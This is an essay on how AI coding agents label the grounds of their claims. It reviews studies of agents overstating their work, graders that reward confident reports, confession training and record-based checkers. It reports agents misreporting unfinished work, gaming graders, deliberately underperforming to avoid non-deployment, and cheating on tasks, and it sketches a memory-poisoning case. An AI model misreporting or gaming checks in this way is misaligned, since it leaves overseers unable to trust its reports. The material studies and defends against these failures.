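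They prefer to call chatbots "proto-asserters", comparing them to a toddler who answers "zoo!" when asked about their day. Toddlers have only some of the abilities that assertion requires, and losing credibility does them little harm. But a child who calls a rhinoceros a dinosaur can still learn from being corrected.

Whether an agent asserts matters less to a developer than whether it observed what it labels "observed". Butlin and Viebahn's thermometer is encouraging because pressing the button should make its readings more accurate, even though nothing is bad for the thermometer. But the button helps only after someone notices an error. People who fear being caught also take care over claims that nobody ends up checking, because they don't know in advance which claims will be checked. An agent would need some substitute for that caution.

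### Detecting an agent's false labels

An agent's false labels may be easier to detect than a person's. Nobody can replay what a Tariana speaker saw at the river, and a referee can't watch last year's experiment. But the developer could use the billing agent's execution record to find a false "observed" on claim 1 in a minute or two.

The record can't show whether an inference was sound, and it only partly helps with claims from training memory. If the agent labelled such a claim "read in the manual" without opening the manual, the record would show that the label was false. But if the agent had opened the manual and still taken the claim from memory, the record would look almost the same as it would for a correct label.

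The developer can also question the agent. *Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) says that someone is accountable to a forum, meaning a person or group they answer to, if the forum can request information about their actions, discuss that information and impose a sanction. Kun thinks too much of today's AI fails this test. The billing agent could do well on the first two parts, since it will answer "Who says that?" at any hour. But it composes a new answer after the event, and may give a convincing explanation for a claim it never checked. The developer should use the answer to find the relevant part of the record and check the claim there.

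A full record makes it possible to detect a false label, but someone still has to read it. The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed commonly skimmed.

### Which agent made the mistake?

Suppose that on Monday the billing agent labels an untested claim "observed", and the developer finds out. On Tuesday the developer opens a new session with the same product. The new agent may run on the same model but have no memory of Monday's session. Meanwhile, thousands of copies are working for other customers. On a large task, the agent in charge and its subordinates may all be copies of one model. A month later, the company may release a new version under the same product name.

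A bad reputation should probably attach to a particular version of the model together with the software around it, because both affect whether the labels are right. The same model might label well in software that keeps tool outputs in view and badly in software that condenses them early. A single session often ends before anyone finds the error, and a product name is too broad if the model behind it changes.

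Copies also have an advantage, because many people can test the same version at once and together check more labels in a week than any human analyst writes. Suppose 5% of a version's "observed" labels are false and the errors are independent. A developer who checks ten of them will probably find no errors. A company that checks 2,000 will find about 100, which is enough to estimate the error rate well and perhaps to learn where the errors occur.

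But somebody has to collect the results. Villagers and forum readers exchange stories about unreliable speakers without planning to. A developer who catches a false label usually just corrects the work, so the next customer doesn't hear about it. A new version of an agent also starts without a record, like a new source under the Admiralty code, even if its predecessor had an excellent one.

### Who bears the cost

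If the developer complains, the agent will probably apologise and run the missing test. The complaint stays in the text that the model reads, so the agent may label more carefully for the rest of the session. This helps, but the agent has lost nothing that it is known to care about, and the effect normally ends with the session. Software that saves notes between sessions could carry the correction forward, but the note would be an instruction, which would help only if the agent followed it.

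People and companies do face consequences. A developer who releases a bad repair has to answer to colleagues. *LLM-generated text is not testimony* applies the same principle to authors who publish a model's text as their own, and rejects the excuse that a model wrote it. The essay argues that readers of such text "can't enforce norms on the thinker", so any pressure has to fall on the person who passes it on. The person held responsible is therefore often the one the false label misled, which makes readers more careful but doesn't directly improve the agent's labels.

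The company that trained the model can improve the labels, but a single false one does it almost no harm. It may lose customers if many people notice a pattern. The law adds some pressure in serious cases. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) explains that the law doesn't treat a chatbot as a speaker, so either the user or the company is responsible when its words cause harm. Companies may dispute their share, as OpenAI did in a Georgia defamation case when it argued that it was not responsible for its chatbot's statements. Courts can award punitive damages to deter others, but only for malice or recklessness, which the paper says probably can't be proved in most cases of harm from AI.

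Only training can penalise the model itself for false labels. If a company lowers the model's reward for them, later copies may label more honestly. The change comes after the conversation in which the mistake occurred, and only if the company finds such mistakes and chooses to penalise them.

### Evidence in place of a speaker who answers later

If no one will answer for a claim later, its author can be required to show the grounds when making it. *No Certificate, No Categorical Speech Act* (Jülich, 2026) proposes this for AI systems that make claims in high-stakes areas, such as whether a politician is corrupt. Journalists and experts usually speak under their own names and face correction, liability and loss of reputation if they are wrong, but a machine's verdict may reach the public with no one clearly accountable for it. Jülich would therefore let a system state flatly that something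 is or isn't so only if it supplies a certificate, meaning grounds that an auditor can check and the public can challenge. Otherwise it must answer "Undetermined".

Claim 4 in the billing report shows how strict this is. If the agent had searched all five repositories, the list of searches could serve as a certificate for "No other service calls the function", provided that a text search would find every kind of call. If it had found a call in the refund service, that line of code would be a certificate for the opposite claim. The agent searched only two repositories, so the only permitted answer is "Undetermined". An average accuracy of 95% would not change this, because the agent would still have shown no grounds for this particular claim. Saying "very likely" would not solve the problem either if readers would still take it as a verdict.

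The rule would make some reports less useful. A developer who must decide today would rather know that two repositories are clear than read only "Undetermined", so the agent should give the partial result too. Jülich also accepts that a certificate doesn't relieve anyone of responsibility. In the corruption example, a certificate might show that payments exceeded a limit of $500,000, but the institutions that chose the limit would still have to defend it. Likewise, the billing agent can show which searches it ran, but somebody at the company has to decide whether they are enough for a release.

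### Human labels that nobody checks

People are not always under scrutiny, and a comparison with agents should not assume that they are. Authors sent PLOS ONE completed checklists that nobody compared with their manuscripts, and reporting barely improved. In work by Kennedy and colleagues, groups that saw overconfident people perform badly still did not lower those people's status. In the formula, *d* is often close to zero for people, and sometimes *c* is too.

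People may still label honestly when nobody is looking. They learn as children that others will ask how they know, and many come to care about the answer for its own sake. A rare but severe penalty can also keep people careful if they can't predict when it will come. A model might pick up similar habits from human writing or from training, but a company would have to test for them.

An agent also lacks some of the motives that distort human labels. It has no career to protect by choosing a safe "moderate confidence", and no paper that might be rejected for stating a limitation frankly. Training could create similar motives, for example if raters prefer reports that sound sure. If it doesn't, the lack of social penalties would matter most for claims that the execution record can't settle, because readers have little besides the agent's honesty to rely on for those claims.

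The table compares the practices by the three parts of social enforcement.

| Practice | Can someone detect a false label? | Can they connect it with the speaker later? | What does it cost the speaker? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidentials | Often, if the listener knows what the speaker could have seen | Yes, in a small community | A challenge on the spot, or a name for incompetence or sorcery |
| Intelligence reports | Sometimes, in the reports that reviewers examine | Yes, within the agency | Standing with supervisors; Directive 203 sets no personal penalty |
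| Scientific papers | Sometimes, through referees or replication, but rarely for unreported work in the laboratory | Yes, because authors sign their papers | Rejection or lost reputation |
| Epistemic-status notes | Rarely, because hours and feelings of confidence leave little trace | Yes, if the author keeps the same name | Readers' trust |
| Agent reports | Often for logged actions, less often for inferences and training memory | Only if someone tracks versions and pools the results | Nothing known for the agent in the conversation; users and companies may pay, and training may change later copies |

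## Training agents to label their claims honestly

Training can make an agent's labels more honest only if it rewards honest reports more than impressive ones. The error rates of current agents suggest that it often doesn't.

### How often agents misreport their work

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 435 reports from randomly chosen coding-agent sessions with the records of the work. It found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of the reports (37.24%), and three or more in 57. The sample included reports that nobody had questioned, whereas Tang and colleagues studied breakdowns that developers had objected to.

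They also classified 339 claims from cases in which an agent backed down after a developer challenged it. In 69.3% of these claims, the agent had overstated what its work achieved, sometimes alongside checks that had passed. One agent passed 225 tests, uploaded its changes and reported "Done", but it had sent the changes to the wrong copy of the project. Another tested a rebuilt plugin with a stand-in for the program the plugin had to work with. The plugin started in 19 milliseconds, so the agent told the user that it should start normally, but it hung when the user next tried it. In both cases, an "observed" label would have been accurate for the tests but would not have supported the agent's conclusion.

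*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) uses a task where the record shows whether the agent's report is true. The researchers asked agents running on 12 models to review a set of files, such as the code of a billing service, and to report how they had scoped the review. The files were short enough for each model to read them all at once. An agent got credit for a file if its tool output contained even one line unique to that file. Even so, the agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. The last three columns of the table divide those incomplete runs by what the agent told the user.

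| Model | Runs with an unread file | Admitted the gap | Did not mention it | Claimed a full review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61.0% | 41.0% | 0.0% | 59.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53.0% | 24.5% | 1.9% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59.0% | 5.1% | 37.3% | 57.6% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82.0% | 24.4% | 65.9% | 9.8% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57.0% | 17.5% | 8.8% | 73.7% |
| All 12 models | 67.9% | 19.6% | 27.5% | 52.8% |

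Grok-4.6's reports seldom contained false claims about its coverage, but they usually omitted the gap in that coverage. A company that penalised only false statements might train its other models to make the same omission. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* counts as failures both claiming work that never happened and leaving errors out of a summary that asserts success.

Smyth and colleagues had also planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of them, while agents that had opened every file missed 32.4%. The rates are probably higher than they would be on routine work. The researchers designed the five review tasks to demand thorough reading, because simpler tasks did not reliably produce false claims, and they developed the tasks mainly by testing Claude Opus.

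Misreporting is different from cheating on the task. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, has recorded agents cheating by searching the internet for solutions and attacking systems that were not their target. An agent that does this and says so has still reported honestly. An agent can also misreport without cheating, for example by claiming to have read all the files when it read only half. A low cheating rate therefore doesn't show that a model's reports are accurate.

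Companies publish some of their own measurements in system cards, which describe how they tested a new model. According to Digital Applied (2026), a digital agency's website, Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5 lists a 4.6% rate of dishonest summaries of coding work, down from 65.2% for the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.6. Yet Fable 5 misled the user in 40 of 100 runs in the file-review test. The tests differ, so both figures could be right, but a developer can't treat 4.6% as the chance that any given report is false. Newer models are also not always more honest. Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5.1 less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models because it more often followed instructions to lie.

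### Why training can reward a confident report

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a grader (a person, a program or another model) scores the attempts, and training makes the model more likely to repeat whatever scored well. If the grader sees the report but not the work, an agent can raise its score either by working better or by describing the same work more favourably, and on a long, tedious task the second takes far less effort.

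Suppose during training the billing agent can write either "No other service calls the function" or "I searched two of the five repositories". A grader that can't see the searches will probably give the first sentence a higher score, so training would teach the agent not to mention that it left three repositories unsearched. Graders also often give a single score to a whole attempt, so if the repair is good but one sentence of the report is false, training reinforces the false sentence along with the repair.

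There is some evidence that this happens. Smyth and colleagues recount that OpenAI attributed its o3 model's false claims about its own actions to graders that had rewarded successful-looking attempts. Yang and colleagues cite Qwen-AgentWorld, a model trained to predict what an agent's tools will return. It learned to add assurances of success to its predictions, which raised its scores from a judge without making the predictions more accurate. But persuasion does not always work on such judges. In another test that Yang and colleagues cite, a fixed persuasive answer containing nothing about the task won less than 1% of comparisons against an old version of GPT-4, although more carefully structured tricks did better.

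Smyth and colleagues offer another possible explanation, which doesn't depend on the grader being fooled. If the training tasks were easy enough, agents may nearly always have done what they reported. Training would then not have distinguished the habit of finishing a job from the habit of saying it was finished, and the difference would show only later, when agents claimed to have finished longer tasks that they hadn't. The researchers did not test either explanation. A company's best remedy depends on which is right, because a grader that reads the execution record would be harder to fool, while training tasks that are too easy need to be replaced with harder ones.

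In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, Ryan Greenblatt calls the general pattern "apparent success seeking". He also finds that models barely seem to try on work that is very hard to check, such as conceptual writing, though he expects this to have partly different causes.

OpenAI's remedy for o3 was to train on impossible tasks and reward the model for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models came out after this change, and in the file-review test they still misled the user in 93.6% of their incomplete runs. Nobody tested a version without the remedy, so it may have helped somewhat, but it does not seem to have taught these models to admit when they left unfinished tasks they could have completed.

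### Scoring rules that make honesty pay

When a claim comes with a probability, a company can choose a penalty that is smallest, on average, for an honest answer. The best-known is the Brier loss, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Let *p* be the true chance that the claim is right and *q* the probability the agent states. The average loss is

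*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*²

Suppose a diagnosis like claim 2 has a 70% chance of being right. If the agent states 0.7, its average loss is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. If it states 0.95, the loss is 0.7 × 0.05² + 0.3 × 0.95² = 0.2725. Stating 0.95 instead of 0.7 reduces the loss slightly when the diagnosis is right, but increases it much more when the diagnosis is wrong.

The squaring is essential. A simpler penalty, the plain distance between the stated probability and the outcome, would reward the agent for claiming certainty.

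| Stated probability | Average Brier loss | Average plain distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.2500 | 0.50 |
| 0.70 | 0.2100 | 0.42 |
| 0.95 | 0.2725 | 0.32 |
| 1.00 | 0.3000 | 0.30 |

A little algebra shows why the Brier loss is lowest at the honest answer, whatever the true chance. The formula above equals

*p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²

The agent can't change the first term by misstating its confidence. The second term is the penalty for dishonesty, and it is zero only when *q* equals *p*. For the overconfident diagnosis, the penalty is 0.25² = 0.0625, which is the difference between 0.2725 and 0.21.

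The first term creates a problem if the agent chooses which claims to make. Even when labeled honestly, a claim with a 60% chance of being true has an average loss of 0.24, while a claim that is almost certainly true has a loss near zero. An agent scored on its average loss could therefore fill the billing report with claims such as "The file still exists" and leave out the doubtful claim about other callers. To prevent this, the grader would have to set the list of questions in advance or reward useful claims separately.

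Damani and colleagues addressed a similar problem in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) by training models with a reward of one point for a correct answer minus the Brier loss on the model's stated confidence. If an answer has probability *p* of being right and the model states that probability honestly, the average reward is *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*². This rises with *p*, so the model still gains by finding the answer most likely to be right. The method greatly improved calibration without reducing accuracy, including on kinds of question not seen in training. Ordinary training, which rewarded only correct answers, made calibration worse.

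In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (2024), Band and colleagues trained a small model, Llama 2 7B, to write passages containing phrases such as "I estimate a 30% chance". They rewarded a passage if a reader could then give well-calibrated answers to related questions. The trained model was better calibrated than models trained for factual accuracy, and about as accurate. This method avoids the problem that people disagree about what "likely" means, because the reward depends on what a reader concludes from the text.

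In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express Their Uncertainty* (2025), Eikema and colleagues trained a model to hedge according to its internal uncertainty. They sampled several answers to the same question, measured how far the answers agreed, and trained the model on its own answers with hedges added to reflect that agreement. Afterwards, the model's hedges matched the variability of its answers much more closely, and the answers themselves changed little. But if a model gives the same false answer every time, this method teaches it to state that answer without a hedge.

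All three studies used questions with answers that the researchers could look up or compare. An agent's claims are harder to score, because somebody has to establish whether the refund service calls the function. A well-calibrated probability also doesn't guarantee that the agent has given the true basis for a claim. An agent could be right to put 95% on a claim and still falsely label it "read in the manual".

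### Confessions

OpenAI has tried asking the model for a separate account of its own conduct. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes how the company trained a version of its GPT-5 Thinking model to do this:

1. The model answers the user, and a grader scores the answer on everything that usually counts, including correctness, style and helpfulness.
2. A further message asks the model for a confession about that answer.
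3. The model lists the instructions and goals that the answer should have met, including unstated ones. It says whether the answer met each of them and why, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgment calls.
4. A separate grader scores the confession alone, on whether the list is complete, the analysis accurate and the uncertainties covered.
5. Training applies this score only to the confession. Admitting a shortcut raises the reward for the confession and leaves the reward for the answer as it was.

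In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence but didn't get the counts right. In its confession, it marked the instruction as not met and wrote that it had annotated the sentences but missed the counts.

The confession grader can make mistakes too, so the model could learn to lie in both outputs. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that telling the truth will usually be easier. Suppose the model has a 10% chance of solving a hard programming task and a 50% chance of tricking the tests, so tricking them gets more reward on average. Suppose also that a false denial would get past the confession grader half the time. The model does better to confess if the grader accepts honest confessions more than half the time, which is likely, because the model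 can point to the trick. A grader can also verify one admitted fault more easily than it can search a whole answer for hidden ones.

OpenAI tested this argument by using a weak grader that was bad at counting words to score both the answers and the confessions. As training went on, the model learned to fool the grader about its answers, but its confessions became more accurate. By the end, it confessed in nearly all the cases where it had broken the instructions. This is encouraging, but a wrong word count is unusually easy to confess. In a long agent task, the evidence of a fault may be in one of several hundred tool calls.

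### What the 4.4% figure measures

OpenAI's main result is a 4.4% probability of "false negatives", averaged over tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. The company defines a false negative as the model not complying with its instructions and then not confessing. As worded, this is a share of all responses, including those in which the model did nothing wrong. The share of violations that the model hid could be much larger.

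If *v* is the share of responses with a violation and *m* is the share of those violations that go unconfessed, then on a single test

*v* × *m* = 0.044

OpenAI's announcement doesn't give the overall rate of violations, so a developer can't tell from the 4.4% alone how much to rely on a confession that reports no problems. If the model broke its instructions in half of its responses, it failed to confess in 8.8% of those cases. If it broke them in a fifth of its responses, it failed to confess in 22% of those cases, and if it broke them in a twentieth, 88%.

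Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after a newer, somewhat improved round of training. For responses without bad behaviour, training made little difference because false confessions were already rare. For responses with bad behaviour, training made the model significantly more likely to label the behaviour as a failure to meet a goal, rather than report only uncertainty about whether it had occurred.

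In one test, however, fewer of the confessions counted as complete after training. The model was told that it would not be deployed if it scored above 50%, which gave it a motive to do badly on purpose. Most of the new failures were borderline cases, in which the model admitted to submitting wrong answers but did not say that it had done so to stay under the limit. An agent's confession could be incomplete in the same way if the agent disclosed that it had skipped a search but not that it had done so to finish sooner.

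Barak and colleagues also gave confessions to a monitor, a second model that checks the first one's behaviour for problems. In many cases, the monitor did worse with a confession than with the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Many of these tests checked whether a hint had influenced the model, which is not exactly wrongdoing, so they did not suit confessions well. A chain of thought may also reveal a problem that nobody asked about, whereas a confession follows a fixed form.

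### Where trained honesty can fail

A confession from the billing agent might list "check whether other services call the function" as a goal and mark it as partly met, but only if the agent knew that three repositories were missing from its search. If it believed that the two it had searched were the only ones, it would honestly report a complete search. OpenAI found that most missed confessions came from this kind of confusion, where the instructions were ambiguous or the model did not realise it had made a mistake. Honesty training can't supply knowledge the model lacks, although a calibrated model might at least hedge more on the kinds of search it often gets wrong.

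The grader of honesty has the same limits. OpenAI's confession grader can score a confession without establishing whether the model broke an instruction. It rewards structured accounts backed by evidence, on the assumption that a true account is easier to produce than a convincing false one. That assumption is weakest for claims about events that leave little evidence, such as whether an agent took a fact from a page it had opened or from its training memory. More capable models may also write better false accounts. OpenAI describes its work as a small-scale proof of concept that it still has to test with more training.

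A habit learned in one setting may not appear in another. Smyth and colleagues cite work by MacDiarmid and others on a model that learned to exploit its graders and then began to misbehave more widely. Standard safety training removed the misbehaviour in tests that resembled chat, but not in agent tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that a model with no observed failures may still be unreliable in some settings.

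Models can also recognise tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic looked for signs of this inside Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the audit transcripts, a judge linked the model's internal sense of being tested to a concrete choice it made, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. Cheema criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, so it is unclear whether models would label their claims less honestly outside a test.

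### How a trained penalty differs from a human one

In training, a company can check an agent's labels on tasks whose answers the company already knows, so a false label is far more likely to be caught than it usually is among people. But the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, normally stay fixed once the model is in use. The billing agent therefore depends entirely on habits it acquired before it saw the billing service, whereas an analyst who slants a report can still lose a supervisor's trust afterward.

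Penalties also discourage people from admitting mistakes, and confessions are an attempt to avoid this problem when training models. Barak and colleagues compare them to an anonymous tip line where wrongdoers can turn themselves in, collect a reward and keep the proceeds. Such a deal would encourage wrongdoing if it were offered to people. In training, it removes a reason to hide a fault, but the model still keeps any reward it earned by misleading the user in its main answer.

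The billing agent could therefore still tell the developer that no other service calls the function, and mention the three unsearched repositories only in a confession that the developer never sees. To prevent this, the software would have to request a confession every time and show it beside the report. The company that trained the model could use confessions to find and fix graders that reward false reports. But if it lowered the reward for each answer whose confession admitted a fault, it would give the model the same reason people have to keep quiet about their faults.

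## Checking an agent's labels against the record of what it did

A developer who can't retrain the billing agent can still ask it to end each report with two lists, one of what it verified and one of what it assumed. The agent might put the test run, the diagnosis and the search for other callers on the first list, and the speed of month-end billing on the second. This would help the developer decide where to start checking. But the agent writes the lists the same way it writes the rest of the report, so "verified" is an unchecked claim until someone compares it with the execution record.

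### Why a "verified" list is only a claim

*AgentSWE* (2026) compares final reports with work records for agents that built other agents. In one part of the test, the records contradicted six reports. In four of these, the agent stated that code worked or that it had verified the code, although the final version had never run. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, reported that its finished program produced the required output in two trial cases, but the file it delivered differed from every version it had run. An earlier version may well have passed, which would have given the agent some basis for its claim, but no evidence that the delivered file worked.

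A much smaller case study, *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation* (2026), rechecks ten fixes reported by agents in a working system. For each claim, it looks for the named code and the place where the program calls it. Four of the ten claims failed, most often because the agent had named the wrong location. Ten claims are too few to estimate a failure rate, but the check takes little work and doesn't require judging whether the fix was good.

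A developer can tighten the request by defining "verified". *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) counts a check only if the agent makes it after finishing the work and gets outside evidence about the result, for instance by running tests or querying a service. A statement that the code "looks correct" doesn't count, and a narrow check counts only for the property it covers. The instructions for a checking agent in *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026) also require it to write "unverified" when it can't run the decisive check, and to explain what is missing and why. Under these rules, claim 4 in the billing report, that no other service calls the repaired function, would no longer be listed as "verified", because the agent couldn't open three of the five repositories.

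The agent may still break the rules, but software can enforce some of them. For example, it can compare the times of the last edit and the last test run, and reject the label "verified" if the edit came later.

### Receipts, tags and a checker

*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) describes NabaOS, a system that automates much of this comparison. Its labels come from Nyāya, a school of Indian philosophy whose theory of knowledge dates from around the second century CE. The school's founding text lists four sources of knowledge: perception, inference, comparison and testimony. Basu takes a fifth, absence, from later thinkers such as Kumārila Bhaṭṭa, and adds a class for claims with no evidence. The classes resemble grammatical evidentials, but they include a separate label, absence, for claims such as "I found no other caller".

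| Label | Claim in an agent's report | What the checker looks for |
|---|---|---|
| Perception (*pratyakṣa*) | Comes directly from a tool's output | Matching counts and facts in that output |
| Inference (*anumāna*) | Goes beyond the output | The facts that the inference starts from |
| Comparison (*upamāna*) | Draws an analogy | Whether the comparison is valid |
| Testimony (*śabda*) | Relies on an outside source | A tool call that fetched the source |
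| Absence (*abhāva*) | States that nothing was found | An empty result |
| Ungrounded | Has no evidence | Nothing; it flags the claim |

NabaOS works in six stages:

1. The user makes a request.
2. The software around the model runs each tool call and writes a receipt, which is a signed entry in the execution record. The receipt gives the tool's name, the time, the number of results and key facts such as names or prices. It also contains hashes of the input and output. A hash is a short code computed from a text, and any change to the text changes the code.
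3. The software gives the model the tool's output and the number of the receipt, but not the key that signs it.
4. The model writes its answer and attaches a self-tag to each factual claim, giving one of the labels and the number of the receipt that supports it.
5. The checker looks up each receipt and compares it with the claim.
6. The user receives the answer with trust ratings, from "Fully Verified" to "Ungrounded".

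The software computes the signature from the receipt's contents and the secret key. Without the key, the model can't produce a valid receipt for a tool call that never happened. The formula as published covers only the receipt's number, the tool's name, the two hashes and the time, although Basu writes that a changed result count would invalidate the signature. To be safe, a checker should recount the results from the original output.

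Claude models supplied the tags about 92% of the time, GPT-4 88% and models with downloadable weights 85%. NabaOS treats an untagged answer as ungrounded. Even without tags, the checker can catch an invented receipt number, a wrong count or a claim that a search found nothing when it returned results. It needs the tags mainly to tell observations from inferences, so an agent that tags every inference as an observation can weaken that part of the check.

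### The billing report under NabaOS

Suppose that the billing agent tags its five claims honestly.

| Claim | Tag | What the checker can confirm | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. All 214 tests pass | Perception | The test run returned 214 passes | Whether any test covers a late-evening payment |
| 2. Time-zone conversion caused the fault | Inference | The wrong dates are in the log | Whether they justify the diagnosis |
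| 3. Timestamps are in UTC | Testimony | The agent opened the provider's page | Whether the page gives UTC, and whether it is right |
| 4. No other service calls the function | Absence | A search outside the billing service returned nothing | Whether the search covered enough code |
| 5. Month-end billing will not slow down | Ungrounded | Nothing | Whether it is true |

Four claims pass and the checker flags the fifth. This is better than the original report because the developer now knows that the agent ran the tests and that nothing supports the claim about month-end speed. But claim 4 passes even though the agent searched only two of the five repositories, because the checker treats an empty result the same way whether the search was narrow or complete.

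The check on inferences is also easy to satisfy, because it confirms only that the facts behind an inference exist, not whether they are relevant to the conclusion. If the agent had tagged claim 5 as an inference from the 214 passing tests, the checker would have found the test run in a receipt and passed the claim, even though passing tests are little evidence of how long a month-end run will take.

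### What the test of NabaOS measured

Basu tested NabaOS on 1,800 invented exchanges between a user and an agent, in English, Hindi, Chinese and Spanish. The agent's answer was correct in 600 of them. In each of the other 1,200, Basu planted an error in an otherwise correct answer, for instance by changing "3 emails" to "5 emails". There were six kinds of error, each used in 200 exchanges.

| Planted error | Share caught |
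|---|---|
| Invented tool call | 94.2% |
| "Nothing found" when there were results | 91.3% |
| Wrong fact | 89.1% |
| Wrong count | 87.6% |
| Inference presented as fact | 82.3% |
| Source that the agent never opened | 78.4% |

NabaOS wrongly flagged 4% of the correct exchanges. The best alternative, a small classifier based on features of the answer's text, caught 68% of the errors and wrongly flagged 10% of the correct exchanges. Asking the model the same question twice and flagging any differences caught 45% of the errors, with 12% false alarms.

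Basu's main result is that NabaOS caught 91% of the errors. The six kinds of error were equally common, so the overall rate should be the average of the rates in the table, which is about 87%. The rates for the four languages do average 91%, but each language had the same number of errors of each kind, so the two averages should be equal. At least one set of figures must be wrong. The difference is about 46 errors out of 1,200, which doesn't change the ranking of the methods, but 87% is the safer figure to use.

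The pattern in the table is plausible. Invented tool calls are the easiest to catch because the checker only needs to look for a receipt. To catch an inference presented as fact, the checker depends partly on the agent's own tag. To check a web source, it may have to fetch the page again, and the page may have changed or be unavailable.

Claims in answers rated "Fully Verified" were correct 98.7% of the time. Most of the errors occurred because a tool returned wrong data, which the receipt recorded unchanged. Ungrounded claims were correct 71.2% of the time, so developers should read that label as "no evidence given", not "probably false".

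### How often an alarm would be right

A false-alarm rate of 4% sounds low, but most reports may contain no error of the kind that NabaOS looks for. Let *b* be the share of reports with such an error, *d* the share of errors that the checker catches, and *f* the share of sound reports that it wrongly flags. The share of alarms that are right is

*bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

Suppose that 5% of reports contain an error. Among 1,000 reports, 50 have one, and NabaOS would catch about 44 of them. It would also flag 4% of the 950 sound reports, which is 38. Of its 82 alarms, 44 would be right, or just over half. A detection rate of 91% instead of 87% would hardly change this. Even catching every error would raise the share of correct alarms to only 57%, because the 38 false alarms would remain. Halving the false-alarm rate instead would raise it to about 70%.

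The share of NabaOS's alarms that are right depends heavily on how common errors are. At the 37% rate that Yang and colleagues found in real reports, about 93% of alarms would be right if NabaOS performed as well as it did in Basu's test. It would probably do worse, because agents often overstate their success. An agent that passes its tests and then wrongly concludes that the task is done may have a valid receipt for everything it cites.

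False alarms may also be more frequent in practice. *Epistemic Guard* (Maxwell, 2026) describes another receipt system, which keeps the signing key in a separate program between the agent and its tools. It counts a call as support for a claim that the agent did something only if the call succeeded, rather than failed, crashed or never started. It was right on 93.2% of 250 prepared cases. On 60 messages from agents using live tools, it caught 25 of the 26 unsupported ones but also flagged 13 of the 34 sound ones, a false-alarm rate of 38%. With only 34 sound messages, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about a quarter to just over half. If the rate were 38% and only 5% of messages contained an error, about one alarm in eight would be right.

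Yang and colleagues tested a detector on real reports, which makes the results easier to apply. They gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the report, the record of the work and a guide to the faults they had found in other reports. It caught 87% of the false or unsupported claims, and 91% of its alarms were right. When they gave the same model the record and only asked whether it could find any unfaithful claims, it caught 60%, and 79% of its alarms were right. One false alarm was about a claim that an installation command had created a certain file. The command had succeeded and normally creates that file, but the detector flagged the claim because nobody had looked for the file afterwards.

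Alarms that are right only half the time can still be worthwhile if the false ones are quick to dismiss. In the cases that Yang and colleagues traced, dealing with a bad claim took an average of 4.3 further messages from the user and 12.7 minutes of recorded work by the agent. Finding a test run in the log takes much less time. But developers who already skim reports may stop opening alarms if too many are false.

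### Retrieving each source before accepting a claim

NabaOS relies partly on tags from the agent it is checking. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) presents a checker called Sauron that doesn't use such tags. It judges an agent's work against a list of criteria, using both the execution record and the final state of the files and data. In one example, a user asks an agent to track February spending and update a savings report, and the agent replies only that it has done so. One criterion is that the report's total for Amazon purchases matches the account data.

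A model acting as investigator searches the record in small steps and proposes claims, each with a pointer to its source. A separate checker retrieves that source, or rejects the claim if it can't. It compares exact values mechanically and sends anything that needs interpretation to another model call, which sees only the claim and the cited passage. In the example, the saved report gives $1,147 for Amazon, but the account data that the agent had retrieved gives $1,832.48, so the work fails that criterion.

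*Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) takes a similar approach. Its program generates the statements about what happened directly from the recorded tool calls, so the agent's summary can't distort them. It also fixes the list of claims before checking begins. A claim stays "unverified" if an objection remains after the last round.

Sanayei and colleagues tested Sauron on 637 pairs of recordings, with a fault planted in one recording of each pair. It caught 97% of the faults and flagged 2% of the clean recordings. At those rates, if 5% of reports contained such faults, about 72% of the reports it flagged would have one. A simpler model-based grader that received the full record caught 84% of the faults and flagged 13% of the clean recordings, so having the record is not enough if the grader doesn't check the relevant parts.

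They also removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered. The full system had an F1 of 0.96, on a scale from 0 to 1 that balances missed failures against false alarms. Removing access to the execution record lowered the score by 0.15, while removing the step that checks each claim against its source lowered it by only 0.03 and cut the cost by 40%. Most of the benefit therefore came from consulting the record. The source check still seems worth including when an error would have serious consequences.

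Sauron did less well on errors that agents had made on their own. In recordings of coding tasks from the public TRAIL collection, it found 43% of the passages that people had marked as errors, and identified both the passage and the type of error in only 10% of cases. It had no access to the final files in this test, and picking the exact passage from a long recording is harder than judging one criterion. It still beat both other methods, but the 97% figure would greatly overstate its performance on real coding work.

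### Claims in an agent's memory

Some agents save notes between sessions, and a claim can lose its label when it enters the notes. He and Yu (2026), in *Stored Is Not Supported*, imagine an agent that reads an untrusted document containing the claim that the user prefers to disclose data publicly. The software later condenses the agent's notes into a user profile, and in a new session the agent tells the user, "You asked me to share this information publicly." In the billing example, a stray code comment could similarly become "You approved the release without a month-end test."

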